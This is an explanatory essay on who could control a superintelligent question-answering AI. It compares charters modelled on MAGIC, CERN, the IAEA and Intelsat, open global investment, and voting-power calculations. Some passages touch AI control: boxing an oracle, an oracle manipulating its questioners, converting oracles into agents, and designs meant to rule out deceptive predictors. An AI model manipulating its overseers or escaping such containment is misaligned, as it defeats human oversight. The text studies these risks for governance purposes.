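# Shared control of a superintelligent question-answerer: international and national institutions

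## What a superintelligent question-answerer is and why control of it matters

An advisory AI is an artificial intelligence system that affects the world only through its answers to questions. People read the answers and decide for themselves what to do. Researchers usually call such a system an oracle. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligent oracle, which nobody has built yet, would outperform the best human experts in practically every field.

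The idea started as a safety measure, since a machine that can only answer questions has fewer ways to do harm than one that can also send email, move money or run a factory. But this limit doesn't restrict the people who question it. A government with sole access could ask for weapon designs, ways into a rival's computer networks, or the rival's most likely next move. This risk has led to proposals to place an advisory AI under a national committee or a consortium, a group of states that jointly owns or governs it. A consortium would work under a charter, the founding treaty or statute that sets its powers, votes and duties. The hard question is whether any such arrangement could withstand its strongest member.

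### Answering and acting

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles with two kinds of system that act, genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, according to the summary of the chapter in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. Suppose a health ministry wants to eliminate malaria. An oracle would return a vaccine recipe and a plan for the trials. A genie told to produce the vaccine would arrange the manufacture and then stop. A sovereign might run clinics, drain wetlands and lobby parliaments for decades without further orders.

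Bostrom notes that each of these types could more or less emulate the others. For example, an oracle that writes out a working design for a genie has come close to supplying one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out a more direct route in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Feeding a question-answerer's own outputs, together with new observations, back into its next query would convert it into an agent. Whether a system is only advisory therefore depends at least as much on how its holders run it as on how engineers built it, and a member state with a private copy could stop limiting it to advice whenever it liked.

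Answers also change the world without any conversion, because people act on them. A published election forecast, for example, can shift votes. Bengio and colleagues describe cases in which any of several forecasts would come true if announced, so even a purely predictive system's choice of forecast in effect determines the outcome.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had a more basic objection, which the same reading-group guide reprints. He argued that the idea of an oracle without goals is confused, because a system that produces superintelligent answers must direct how it acquires knowledge and pick a good response from a vast number of bad ones, which is already goal-directed work. A consortium would have to worry about its members' aims in any case, and if Yudkowsky is right, it would also have to worry about the machine's.

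### The power of whoever asks

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is the standard treatment of oracles. Much of it concerns control of the machine, including physical confinement, the design of its motives, and the risk that it manipulates the people who talk to it. It also argues that the first group to hold a working oracle would gain immense power, because the answers would give that group the tools to impose its preferred future on everyone else.

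This can happen even if the oracle works as intended. It only produces text, but a group with laboratories, factories and soldiers can carry out what the text describes. A group without these resources can ask how to get them, including what to invent and sell first, which companies to buy and which officials to persuade. A group can also ask how to stop anyone else from building a second oracle, and a good answer would turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

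The first group to control a superintelligent question-answerer might not win outright. Factories take time to build even with perfect instructions, and rivals may notice the construction. Being first is also worth less if several laboratories reach the same capability within months of each other. Smaller members of a consortium would still be at a disadvantage, because the state with the largest industry and army can use the answers fastest. Fair voting rules and an equal right to ask questions would not by themselves give members equal power.

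Clay Farris Naff, a science writer who commented on the reading-group guide, argued that an obedient oracle controlled by a dictator would serve the dictator. He therefore preferred a machine with enough autonomy to refuse a genocidal command, even though an oracle seems safer. But somebody has to decide what the machine refuses, and whoever decides holds much of the power that the refusals were meant to limit. Shared control gives the power to refuse to people instead, so how well it works depends on who those people are and who can replace them.

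Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish prediction questions from problem-solving questions, and consider the second kind riskier when few people know the answers. A prediction question asks what will happen, perhaps on some condition, such as how many people a new strain of influenza will kill if schools stay open. A problem-solving question asks how to bring something about, such as how a laboratory can make a vaccine against that strain within a month. A solution is a tool, and its holders can use it on people who do not know that it exists. For example, a method for breaking a common cipher is very valuable to an intelligence agency if no one else has it, but loses most of that value once every bank has read it and changed its software. A forecast can be valuable too, but its holder still has to work out what to do.

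The distinction is useful, but a questioner can get around it with a standard technique from computer science. Suppose that 10,000 binary digits are enough to describe any design for some device, and that at least one design works. Trying them all could take 2^10,000 attempts. With a reliable predictor, the questioner can instead ask whether any working design has 1 as its first digit, record 1 for yes or 0 for no, and then ask about the second digit, keeping the first fixed. After 10,000 such questions, the questioner has a complete working design without having asked how to do anything. If a rule allowed only predictions, somebody would therefore also need to review the questions as a series.

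*Thinking inside the box* includes proposals for vetting questions, but the design of institutions is outside its scope. It leaves open who would vet the questions, who would appoint the vetters and who could overrule them.

### Weights, compute and capture

A trained AI model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives good outputs. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Unlike a thief who takes uranium, someone who copies weights leaves the owner with everything, and the owner may not notice. A member that stole a copy could ask it questions without winning votes or persuading a question panel.

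Anyone holding the weights would still need compute to ask the system questions. Compute is the processing capacity needed to train a model or answer a question, and in practice it means specialised chips, buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity. It is much harder to hide or carry away than weights are. Controlling compute gives a different kind of power over the system, the ability to slow it down or switch it off. Compute also limits how many questions can be asked, because each answer uses some and hard questions can use a lot, so the members of a consortium would compete for it.

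An institution is captured when one member or a few control it against its stated purpose or the interests of the other members. A state can capture a body without openly seizing it, through its votes or budget, by supplying most of the staff, or by hosting the machines on its territory, under its courts' jurisdiction or at its companies. With an advisory AI, the strongest member could also leave the institution formally intact and run a copy of the weights at home, a risk that most international bodies never face.

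### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems have recently solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it working with Anthropic's model Claude, according to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. The leading laboratories also have stronger models than the ones they release. An unreleased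 Claude research model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, with a proof that passed three independent checking programs in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal research model sped up more than 30 biology programs about fourfold on average, whereas the company's named model Mythos 5.1 had sped up seven, by at most 2.5 times. Most deployed systems also carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes Claude working largely on its own for 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. An advisory AI would therefore be deliberately more limited than what companies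 already sell.

### Designs that aim only to predict

The best-developed attempt at such a step is Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and collaborators. Their 2025 proposal lists three uses for it: helping human scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping researchers build smarter systems safely. *AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the second use with an example in which an agent proposes to deploy a software patch and a separate predictor estimates what the patch would do.

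*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the predictor would work. Developers first rewrite the training text so that it distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The predictor then learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given that evidence and a set of starting assumptions. Training never rewards it for what happens in the world after it answers, so it has no incentive to favor one outcome over another. In partial reply to Yudkowsky, the design puts any goal-directed work the system needs into separate program code, which people can inspect and the predictor checks for likely harm.

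The safety argument is that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that score equally well on the training objective, and C is the factor by which training might accidentally raise that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both quantities to be small but do not measure them for a working system. They also list requirements for rewriting the text but do not give a finished algorithm. LawZero (2026), the Montreal organisation behind the design, is still developing it and announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for the work.

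The 2026 safety argument covers harm that arises from the predictor itself. It expressly excludes harm done by people who misuse an honest predictor, and this exclusion matters most for a consortium. Even if the safety argument succeeds, it would not affect the 2012 argument about the holder's power. It might even strengthen that argument, since an oracle whose answers everyone can trust is more worth controlling than one whose answers might be deceptive.

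### What a charter must settle

The drafters would first have to choose between a joint laboratory like CERN (the European particle physics centre), an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and some other kind of body. They would then have to decide whether votes should depend on money, population or statehood alone. Powerful states have captured international organisations before, and the drafters would need to know how. Location may matter more than any voting rule, because the host state can cut the others off. American access restrictions in 2026 made that more likely.

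Once the system runs, there will be more questions than compute to answer them, so somebody must decide how to ration the compute, which questions to forbid, and whether the answers go to every member, to the public or only to the state that asked. Members will promise to share the benefits, and poorer states will want a reason to believe them. States outside the consortium will be affected by the system's answers and may want a say. A member that leaves takes its retained knowledge with it, meaning the answers and skills that no treaty can erase, and it may leave in order to build its own system. If the states never agree and one of them holds the system alone, the only checks left will be that state's own legislature, courts and committees.

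## Choosing the kind of institution

The drafters must first decide what the body would do. It could build the advisory AI, run it for its members, own it while a hired company does the technical work, or only inspect others who do this work. Many other decisions depend on this one, because whoever runs the AI receives the questions and can delay or refuse them.

Most proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do essentially any economically useful task as well as a skilled person. Such a system might take actions and also answer questions, so the proposals cover who may build it in much more detail than who may ask it questions. A charter for an advisory AI would have to add detailed rules about who may ask.

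### One body with a monopoly

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority to the United Nations. Under the Baruch Plan, the authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. National laboratories could do safer work if the authority licensed and inspected them. A state that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

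The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It also expected Western states to outvote it in the new authority, where it would have no veto. In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Security Council never approved the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The Soviet Union didn't trust the United States to give up its lead, and it had a good chance of catching up by itself. China could reason the same way today about an AI monopoly designed by Americans.

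Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a similar monopoly for AI. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of computation. Member states would require cloud-computing companies to block large training runs elsewhere, and would restrict exports of AI chips to states that didn't join. Researchers at one secure site without an internet connection would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe before making them more capable. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The companion proposal *Taking control* (2023) argues that a worldwide cap on computing would let the researchers work without racing anyone.

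Hausenloy and colleagues want many states to join the ban but few people to join the most advanced research, and only cleared staff would use MAGIC's strongest systems. A small member's government would therefore probably never question those systems directly. It would receive results that the staff had vetted, at first scientific ones such as new medical treatments. Members would support the project jointly, but the proposal has no formula for dividing the cost. It also sets aside political feasibility, which is where the Baruch Plan failed.

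A monopoly would make capture more dangerous, because a state that seized the site would hold the only system of its kind, and the other members would have no second system with which to check its answers. Miotti, one of the three who proposed MAGIC, now calls for an outright prohibition in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). A prohibition would leave no system to share, but governments would still have to stop everyone from building one, as they would under MAGIC.

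### A shared laboratory

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, when none could afford particle accelerators on the American scale. Members pay according to national income, committees of scientists choose the experiments, and CERN must publish the results. An advisory AI run this way would take questions from researchers in the member states, and a scientific panel would choose which questions to put to it.

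CERN had favourable conditions, none of which would hold for a superintelligent adviser. Particle physics had few direct military or commercial uses, so no member lost much when another learned something. The United States, which led the field, encouraged the project. Visiting physicists also could not take the accelerator with them. A superintelligent adviser's answers could be worth a great deal to the first state that read them, and a visitor might copy its weights.

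People use "CERN for AI" to mean several things, including a public rival to the commercial laboratories, an institute that tests other people's models, and a way to secure computing capacity for Europe. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, makes the European case. Its *CERN for AI* argues that a joint effort would give Europe the infrastructure to build its own frontier models, while its *Building CERN for AI* stresses research freedom and systems that people can trust. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, cares more about ending the waste that comes from developers working separately. His *My recent lecture at Berkeley* compares AI development to a world where each building has a single builder, who lacks the time and expertise to build it well and can't team up with other builders.

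The most detailed recent proposal of this kind leaves out the two strongest states, the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing capacity but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. It puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. A bridge power can buy foreign systems and risk losing access, or do without them and fall behind. The Blueprint proposes that members instead pool their compute, data and researchers in a few core facilities, with some of the computing spread among the members.

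The economic argument is that training a model costs the same whether one country or twenty use it afterwards, while the cost of answering questions grows with the number of users. Members could therefore split the training cost and each pay for their own use. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. A group of rich countries could afford those sums. But the Blueprint's notes cite a forecast of clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028, and at that price the group would struggle to keep up.

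Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive access in proportion. The founders would decide whether to license the model, run it centrally for members, or release it to everyone. The Blueprint assumes licensing for illustration. For an advisory AI, the choice among these three would matter more than almost anything else in the charter, because only central operation would keep the questions under shared control. If licensed members held their own copies, each could ask whatever it liked, and the consortium could not ration or refuse questions.

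Leaving out the United States and China makes capture less likely, since no remaining member would be much more powerful than the others. The United States would still have influence, because the partnership would depend on chips from American companies. Building the partnership could also take too long. Airbus, which Abecassis and colleagues cite as a precedent, took about three decades to catch up with Boeing. They acknowledge that the historical models would need major changes to work fast enough for AI.

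### An inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, inspects nuclear material but doesn't run power stations. Its inspectors measure the material, seal it, and compare what they find with each government's records. Member states pay for the inspections through the agency's budget.

IAEA inspection worked as well as it did partly because uranium and plutonium can be measured and the plants that make them usable in bombs are hard to hide. The United States and the Soviet Union also both wanted to keep other countries from getting bombs, and states that accepted inspection got help with civilian nuclear power. But Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. The IAEA can report a violator to the Security Council but can't punish it. And the five states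 that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers kept their weapons and accept inspection only where they choose. A close copy of the IAEA might therefore restrain every state except the strongest.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for an agency like the IAEA to oversee any AI project above a threshold of capability or computing power. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deployed them. It could start by tracking compute and energy use. They wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and individual countries to handle issues such as what an AI may say. The agency would therefore largely not decide which questions people could ask an advisory AI.

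An inspectorate could not ration questions even with a wider remit. Suppose two states each hold a copy of the advisory AI and a third has none. Inspectors could count the chips in the first two states, test both copies, and limit how many hours a day each one runs. The third state would still get no answers, and the two holders could spend all their permitted hours on weapons and none on vaccines. To change this, the inspectors would have to run the machine themselves, because they would need to receive every question, decide which to answer first, and make the machine answer people its owner would rather turn away.

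Checks after the event would also work less well than they do for uranium. Inspectors can detect missing nuclear material by comparing the records with what is in storage, but this method wouldn't detect someone reading an answer, because nothing goes missing.

The IAEA has one resource to hand out, a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that lose their normal supply of reactor fuel. It can hand out this fuel because it bought it. An AI agency that wanted to let states without their own system ask questions would likewise need compute and a copy of the system, or a binding right to use someone else's.

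### The case for inspectors over a laboratory

Some people who work on AI safety think that a CERN for AI is a distraction and that governments should put their effort into an inspectorate. They argue that a joint laboratory would reduce the danger only if the leading companies stopped their own work and merged into it, which they consider very unlikely. Otherwise, they say, the laboratory would just be another competitor, probably some generations behind.

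This is a good argument against a laboratory meant to make the race safer. It is weaker if the aim is access, since even a slower laboratory would give its members a system that no foreign government could switch off. How useful that is depends on how far the laboratory lags behind the leader. A six-month lag might not matter for medical research, but it could be decisive if the leader were already asking a superintelligent adviser how to stay ahead.

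Security is a harder problem. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, asks how a laboratory with staff from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, could prevent theft of its code or models. CERN never had to solve this problem for physics. The MAGIC proposal relies on clearances, separate teams and a small inner group, but states with no one in that group would have to trust the states represented in it.

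Supporters of an inspectorate also say that AI safety needs enforcement more than it needs research. They want governments to agree first on what to prohibit, and then create a body to verify compliance. The ozone treaties developed in roughly this way, with a general agreement in 1985 and specific limits from 1987 that governments later tightened. Nuclear history is a weaker precedent for that order, because the IAEA opened thirteen years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. The IAEA attracted members partly by offering them technology, and a laboratory could similarly give states something in return for accepting limits on AI.

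Prominent supporters don't all fall into two camps. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called for an equivalent of the IAEA. But when an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked him about a pause by all the big companies, he said he thought he would support one and described a long-held hope for scientific collaboration as AGI came near, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

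I think a consortium would need both to run a shared machine and to inspect its members. MAGIC's ban on outside training would need verification, and Hausenloy and colleagues compare that part of their plan to an IAEA for AI. A body that rations questions on a shared machine would also need inspectors, because a member with a second machine at home could get around the rules.

### A jointly owned utility

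States can also own a machine together and pay a company to run it. Intelsat, the consortium behind the first global system of communications satellites, worked this way. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recount its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought.

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the first agreements in 1964. Members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In return, they received profits and free access to the technical information. COMSAT, a company the US government had established, managed the system and hired other firms to develop the technology. Members' votes were weighted by how much they used the system, which gave the United States a majority. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent,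 in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The United States could have built the system alone, and its allies had not pressed it to share. Forethought's study attributes the decision to share to Cold War politics. Washington wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly serving only rich countries. Washington also needed other countries' consent, because the satellites were of little use without ground stations abroad.

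Unlike a satellite network, a superintelligent adviser would need no foreign ground stations, so its owner could use it without anyone else's consent. Allies would need something else to bargain with. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, and the best example is the supply of chips and the machines that make them. This gives a few countries leverage, but only until the leader has enough chips or learns to make its own.

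Intelsat also had an easier job than an AI consortium would. Armed forces built separate satellite systems, so members did not have to share their most sensitive traffic. Members also couldn't learn how to build better satellites by making calls over Intelsat, as they might learn how to build a better AI by questioning a shared one. The strongest member of an AI consortium would want a separate system for military questions too, and that system could do everything the shared one did.

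American dominance of Intelsat faded, as the first agreements had anticipated. New terms in 1973 reduced the American vote and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. Domestic and regional satellites, and then fibre-optic cables, later took some of its business. With the Cold War over and competition growing, the richer members lost interest in the shared system, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

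MacAskill turned this history into a plain-English draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay one or more companies to develop AGI, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Members would need approval to train models using more than 10^27 operations. The limit suggested for MAGIC in 2023 was 10^24, a thousand times lower, so a charter with a fixed number could be out of date within a few years.

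The draft treaty would let cooperative outsiders buy access to some models, but it has no rule for dividing use of the strongest system among members. It requires a two-thirds majority for a list of major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights. Dividing use is not on that list, so it would presumably need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold by itself. Anyone adapting the treaty for an advisory AI would have to add this decision to the list, or the other members could lose their access by a simple majority vote.

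The treaty would also be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreements. Members would have to negotiate permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Five years was a short time in the satellite business, but it might be long enough for the leading member to use a superintelligent adviser to gain an advantage that no later treaty could undo.

### Shares in a company

Bostrom proposes open global investment, a model that needs no new international organisation. One or more companies would develop AGI with investors' money, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Some shares might carry extra votes, and companies might reserve these shares for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

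A foreign government could own a fifth of the company and collect its dividends but have no access to the advisory AI, because owning shares would not include the right to ask it questions. The company would decide what to sell, to whom, at what price and with what restrictions, and the host state could block a sale. Bostrom expects that a host government might restrict exports of AI services on security grounds, and might even keep the best systems from its own citizens.

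The precedent here is ordinary company law, which is older and better tested than any AI treaty would be. But it protects investors only as long as the host state respects their property, and a successful AGI company would be unusually tempting to seize. To deter seizure, Bostrom suggests public pledges, treaties, assets in other countries, and wide ownership among the host state's own elites, who would lose money if their government took over the company. These measures would give the government more to lose, but it might still seize the company if it expected the adviser to make it dominant.

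Bostrom defends the model as fairer than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). His rough estimate is 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. The difference is small and concerns money and influence over the company, not access to answers. Critics also object to the windfall that founders and early investors would receive after helping to create the danger.

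A bigger limitation here is that Bostrom means the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, after which governance may need fundamental changes. The drafters could use it to help decide who owns the company that builds a superintelligent adviser, but they would still need a plan for who may use the adviser.

### International, American, private or UN-led

In the same January 2026 note, MacAskill compares an international project with three alternatives. By an international project, he mainly means a coalition of democracies that includes the United States.

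He argues that a coalition would have advantages over a project run by the US government alone. It would limit any one country's power and so reduce the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship. It would also have more legitimacy and be more likely to share benefits formally. By combining resources, it might gain a large enough lead to pause when development became dangerous. But a coalition would be more bureaucratic, which could lead to mistakes or let competitors catch up, and more participants would make secrets harder to keep.

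Private development under regulation would spread power more widely and probably produce more innovation. An international project would be more likely to achieve a monopoly, which could reduce racing and allow more time for safety work. Governments might also protect the weights better than companies do. But an international project would concentrate power, which someone could abuse.

A project under the United Nations would have the most legitimacy and the best chance of including China. MacAskill considers it less feasible, more prone to Security Council deadlock, and likely to require more concessions to authoritarian governments. But a coalition without China could provoke a race or a conflict.

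He tentatively concludes that the coalition is the best feasible option, and that most of its value would come from a monopoly on AGI and a real obstacle to dictatorship in the leading country. His draft is weaker on the obstacle to dictatorship, because the United States could decide so much alone. Bostrom doubts that a new international body could be set up quickly or compete with companies, and notes that no international organisation runs a frontier AI project today.

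American participation looks unlikely for now. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) records. The same week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also asked the UN for global cooperation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

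Most other proposals from the second half of 2026 would set rules and limits for AI rather than create a jointly owned machine. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports one call for nuclear-style regulation, and Robinson and Üzümcü's *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) draws on the control of nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, an inclusive framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree to limit how capable their systems become, with safeguards before each increase, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Such measures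 might slow the arrival of a superintelligent adviser, but they would not give other states the right to ask it questions.

MacAskill wrote his draft in case political opinion changes suddenly, and he thinks American leaders would be more likely to join if they came to expect very rapid AI progress. Until then, the middle-power partnership and open global investment have the advantage that they could start without the United States signing a treaty.

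| The drafters' main aim | Model that fits best | Who could put questions | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent any state from having its own system | Monopoly with a ban elsewhere, such as MAGIC | Cleared staff; members receive vetted results | A major power stays out, or someone seizes the only system |
| Support open scientific research | Shared laboratory like CERN | Researchers whom a scientific panel selects | Theft of the weights, or faster private rivals |
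| Free middle powers from dependence on American and Chinese systems | Middle-power partnership | Members, through licences or a central service | It falls behind or loses its supply of chips |
| Persuade the leading state to share | Jointly owned utility like Intelsat | Paying members, under rules the charter must add | The leading state controls ordinary decisions |
| Start soon with little public money | Open global investment | Customers whom the company accepts and the host state allows | The host state blocks sales or seizes the company |
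| Check that every developer follows safety rules | Inspectorate like the IAEA | Each owner of a system | States without a system get no answers |
| Ration questions fairly among states | A body that runs the system centrally, with inspectors to look for others | Members, within their allotted shares | The strongest member secretly runs its own copy |

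## Writing the voting rules

Whatever kind of body the drafters choose, somebody has to approve its budget, admit new members, decide who may question the advisory AI and suspend states that break the rules. Voting rules that let one member decide all this allow it to dominate the others, but if the rules require nearly everyone's consent, the body may deadlock. A deadlock would hurt a state with its own system less, because it could keep asking questions while the others argued.

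### Ways of counting votes

The UN General Assembly gives every state one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has as much voting power as India. Small states like this rule, but most of the states that would pay for the machine don't. According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, the United States kept the UN out of the founding negotiations partly because it expected the UN to favour one vote per state.

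Under weighted voting, some members' votes count for more than others', usually because those members contribute more money. This helps to raise money. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) reviews research on the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. The paper describes a model by Blomberg and Broz in which rich countries are more willing to contribute when votes depend on contributions.

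The basis for weighting votes can matter a lot. Intelsat based its first shares on expected use, which it estimated from international telephone traffic. But according to Forethought's history, domestic calls over 2,000 kilometres also counted, and calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share. If an AI consortium based votes on use, the member that asked the most questions would gain votes, which it could use to get itself more questions.

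Drafters can also separate votes from claims on profits. In one example from Bostrom's model of a company open to investors worldwide, shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Suppose such a company had 99 one-vote shares and one 1,000-vote share, all with the same claim on profits. The owner of the 1,000-vote share would receive 1% of the profits but cast 1,000 of the 1,099 votes, or 91%.

A supermajority rule sets the threshold for passing a decision above one half of the votes. A veto is the power to stop a decision alone. A charter can grant vetoes by name, as the UN Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council. A member can also have a veto because of its share of the votes. If decisions need two-thirds of the votes, any member with more than a third can block them alone. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the United States alone can veto charter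 amendments at some international financial institutions. A double majority rule requires a decision to pass two separate counts, such as one by shares and one by number of states.

### Why a vote share is not the same as power

The usual measure of voting power is the Banzhaf index. To calculate it, one lists every winning coalition, meaning every group of members with enough votes to pass a decision. A member is critical to a coalition if the coalition would lose without it. The index is the member's share of all the critical positions:

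β_i = η_i / (η_1 + η_2 + … + η_n)

Here η_i is the number of winning coalitions to which member i is critical, and n is the number of members.

Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a decision needs more than half.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A holds three of the five critical positions, so its index is 60%. B and C hold one each, so both score 20%, although B has 49 times as many votes as C. If the threshold rises to two-thirds and the votes stay the same, A and C can no longer win together. A and B then score 50% each, and C scores zero.

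Luxembourg had a vote but no power over Commission proposals in the original six-member council of the European Economic Community. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one. A decision on a proposal from the Commission needed 12. The other members' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never total exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. A member can also gain power when its share of the votes is cut. Petróczy cites a study of an IMF reform that had this effect on 38 countries.

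The sociologist James Coleman proposed a companion measure, the share of all possible coalitions that win. A low share means that the body will often deadlock. In the example above, there are eight possible coalitions, including the one with no members. Three of them win under the simple majority rule and two under the two-thirds rule.

Both measures treat every coalition as equally likely, but allies usually vote together. Petróczy describes an alternative index that takes countries' political and economic ties into account. At a high threshold, the group of countries that the Netherlands represents at the IMF scored higher on this index than the United States. The Banzhaf index is therefore best for checking what a rule makes possible before anyone knows how the members will behave.

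### What the American majority means in MacAskill's draft

William MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought ties votes to equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained large models without permission or attacked members. These countries would split half of the 10% equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

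Since the United States would hold a simple majority by itself, it would score 100% on the Banzhaf index for ordinary decisions and everyone else would score zero. The other founders would supply 15% of the capital but have no formal power over these decisions. MacAskill accepts this because he doubts the United States would agree to less, and because decisions would be faster.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. None could pass without the United States, since the others have at most 48%. The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points, which the other eight founders could barely supply if they all agreed. In MacAskill's summary, major decisions also need the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision, even if they owned only a few per cent of the equity.

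The treaty text in his appendix leaves out this count of founders, perhaps by oversight. If negotiators copied the text, two-thirds of the votes would be enough, and the United States might reach that share by itself. The draft does not settle whether votes drop out of the total when a company buys the shares. The United States remains at 52% if they stay in, but its share depends on who buys if they drop out.

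| Who holds the 23% for sale | US share of the votes | Could the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of it | 52/100 = 52.0% | No |
| Countries buy 2 points and companies 21 | 52/79 = 65.8% | No, by less than one point |
| Companies buy all of it | 52/77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| Nobody has bought any yet | 52/77 = 67.5% | Yes |

The last row matters most because it describes the project's first day if only issued shares count. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so non-members' 10% might also carry no votes, which would raise the American share to 52/67, or 77.6%. Amending the treaty is one of the major decisions, so the United States could rewrite all the other rules with two-thirds of the votes, unless the founders' count prevented it.

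That count would make a large difference. With the United States holding over two-thirds of the votes, a major decision would need its support and that of at least five of the other eight founders. There are 93 such coalitions, and the United States is critical to all of them. Each other founder is critical to the 35 that include it and exactly four of the other seven non-American founders. Of the 93 + 8 × 35 = 373 critical positions, the United States would hold 24.9% and each other founder 9.4%, though the others would own less than 2% of the equity each, on average. Deadlock would also be more likely, since only 93 of the 512 possible coalitions of founders, or 18%, could pass a major decision.

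The index probably overstates how independent these eight countries would be. Several rely on the United States for their defence, and powerful states often get their way outside formal votes. But a group that agreed in advance to vote together could offset some of this influence, since any four founders together would have a veto. The European countries negotiated as a bloc with the United States over Intelsat for a similar reason.

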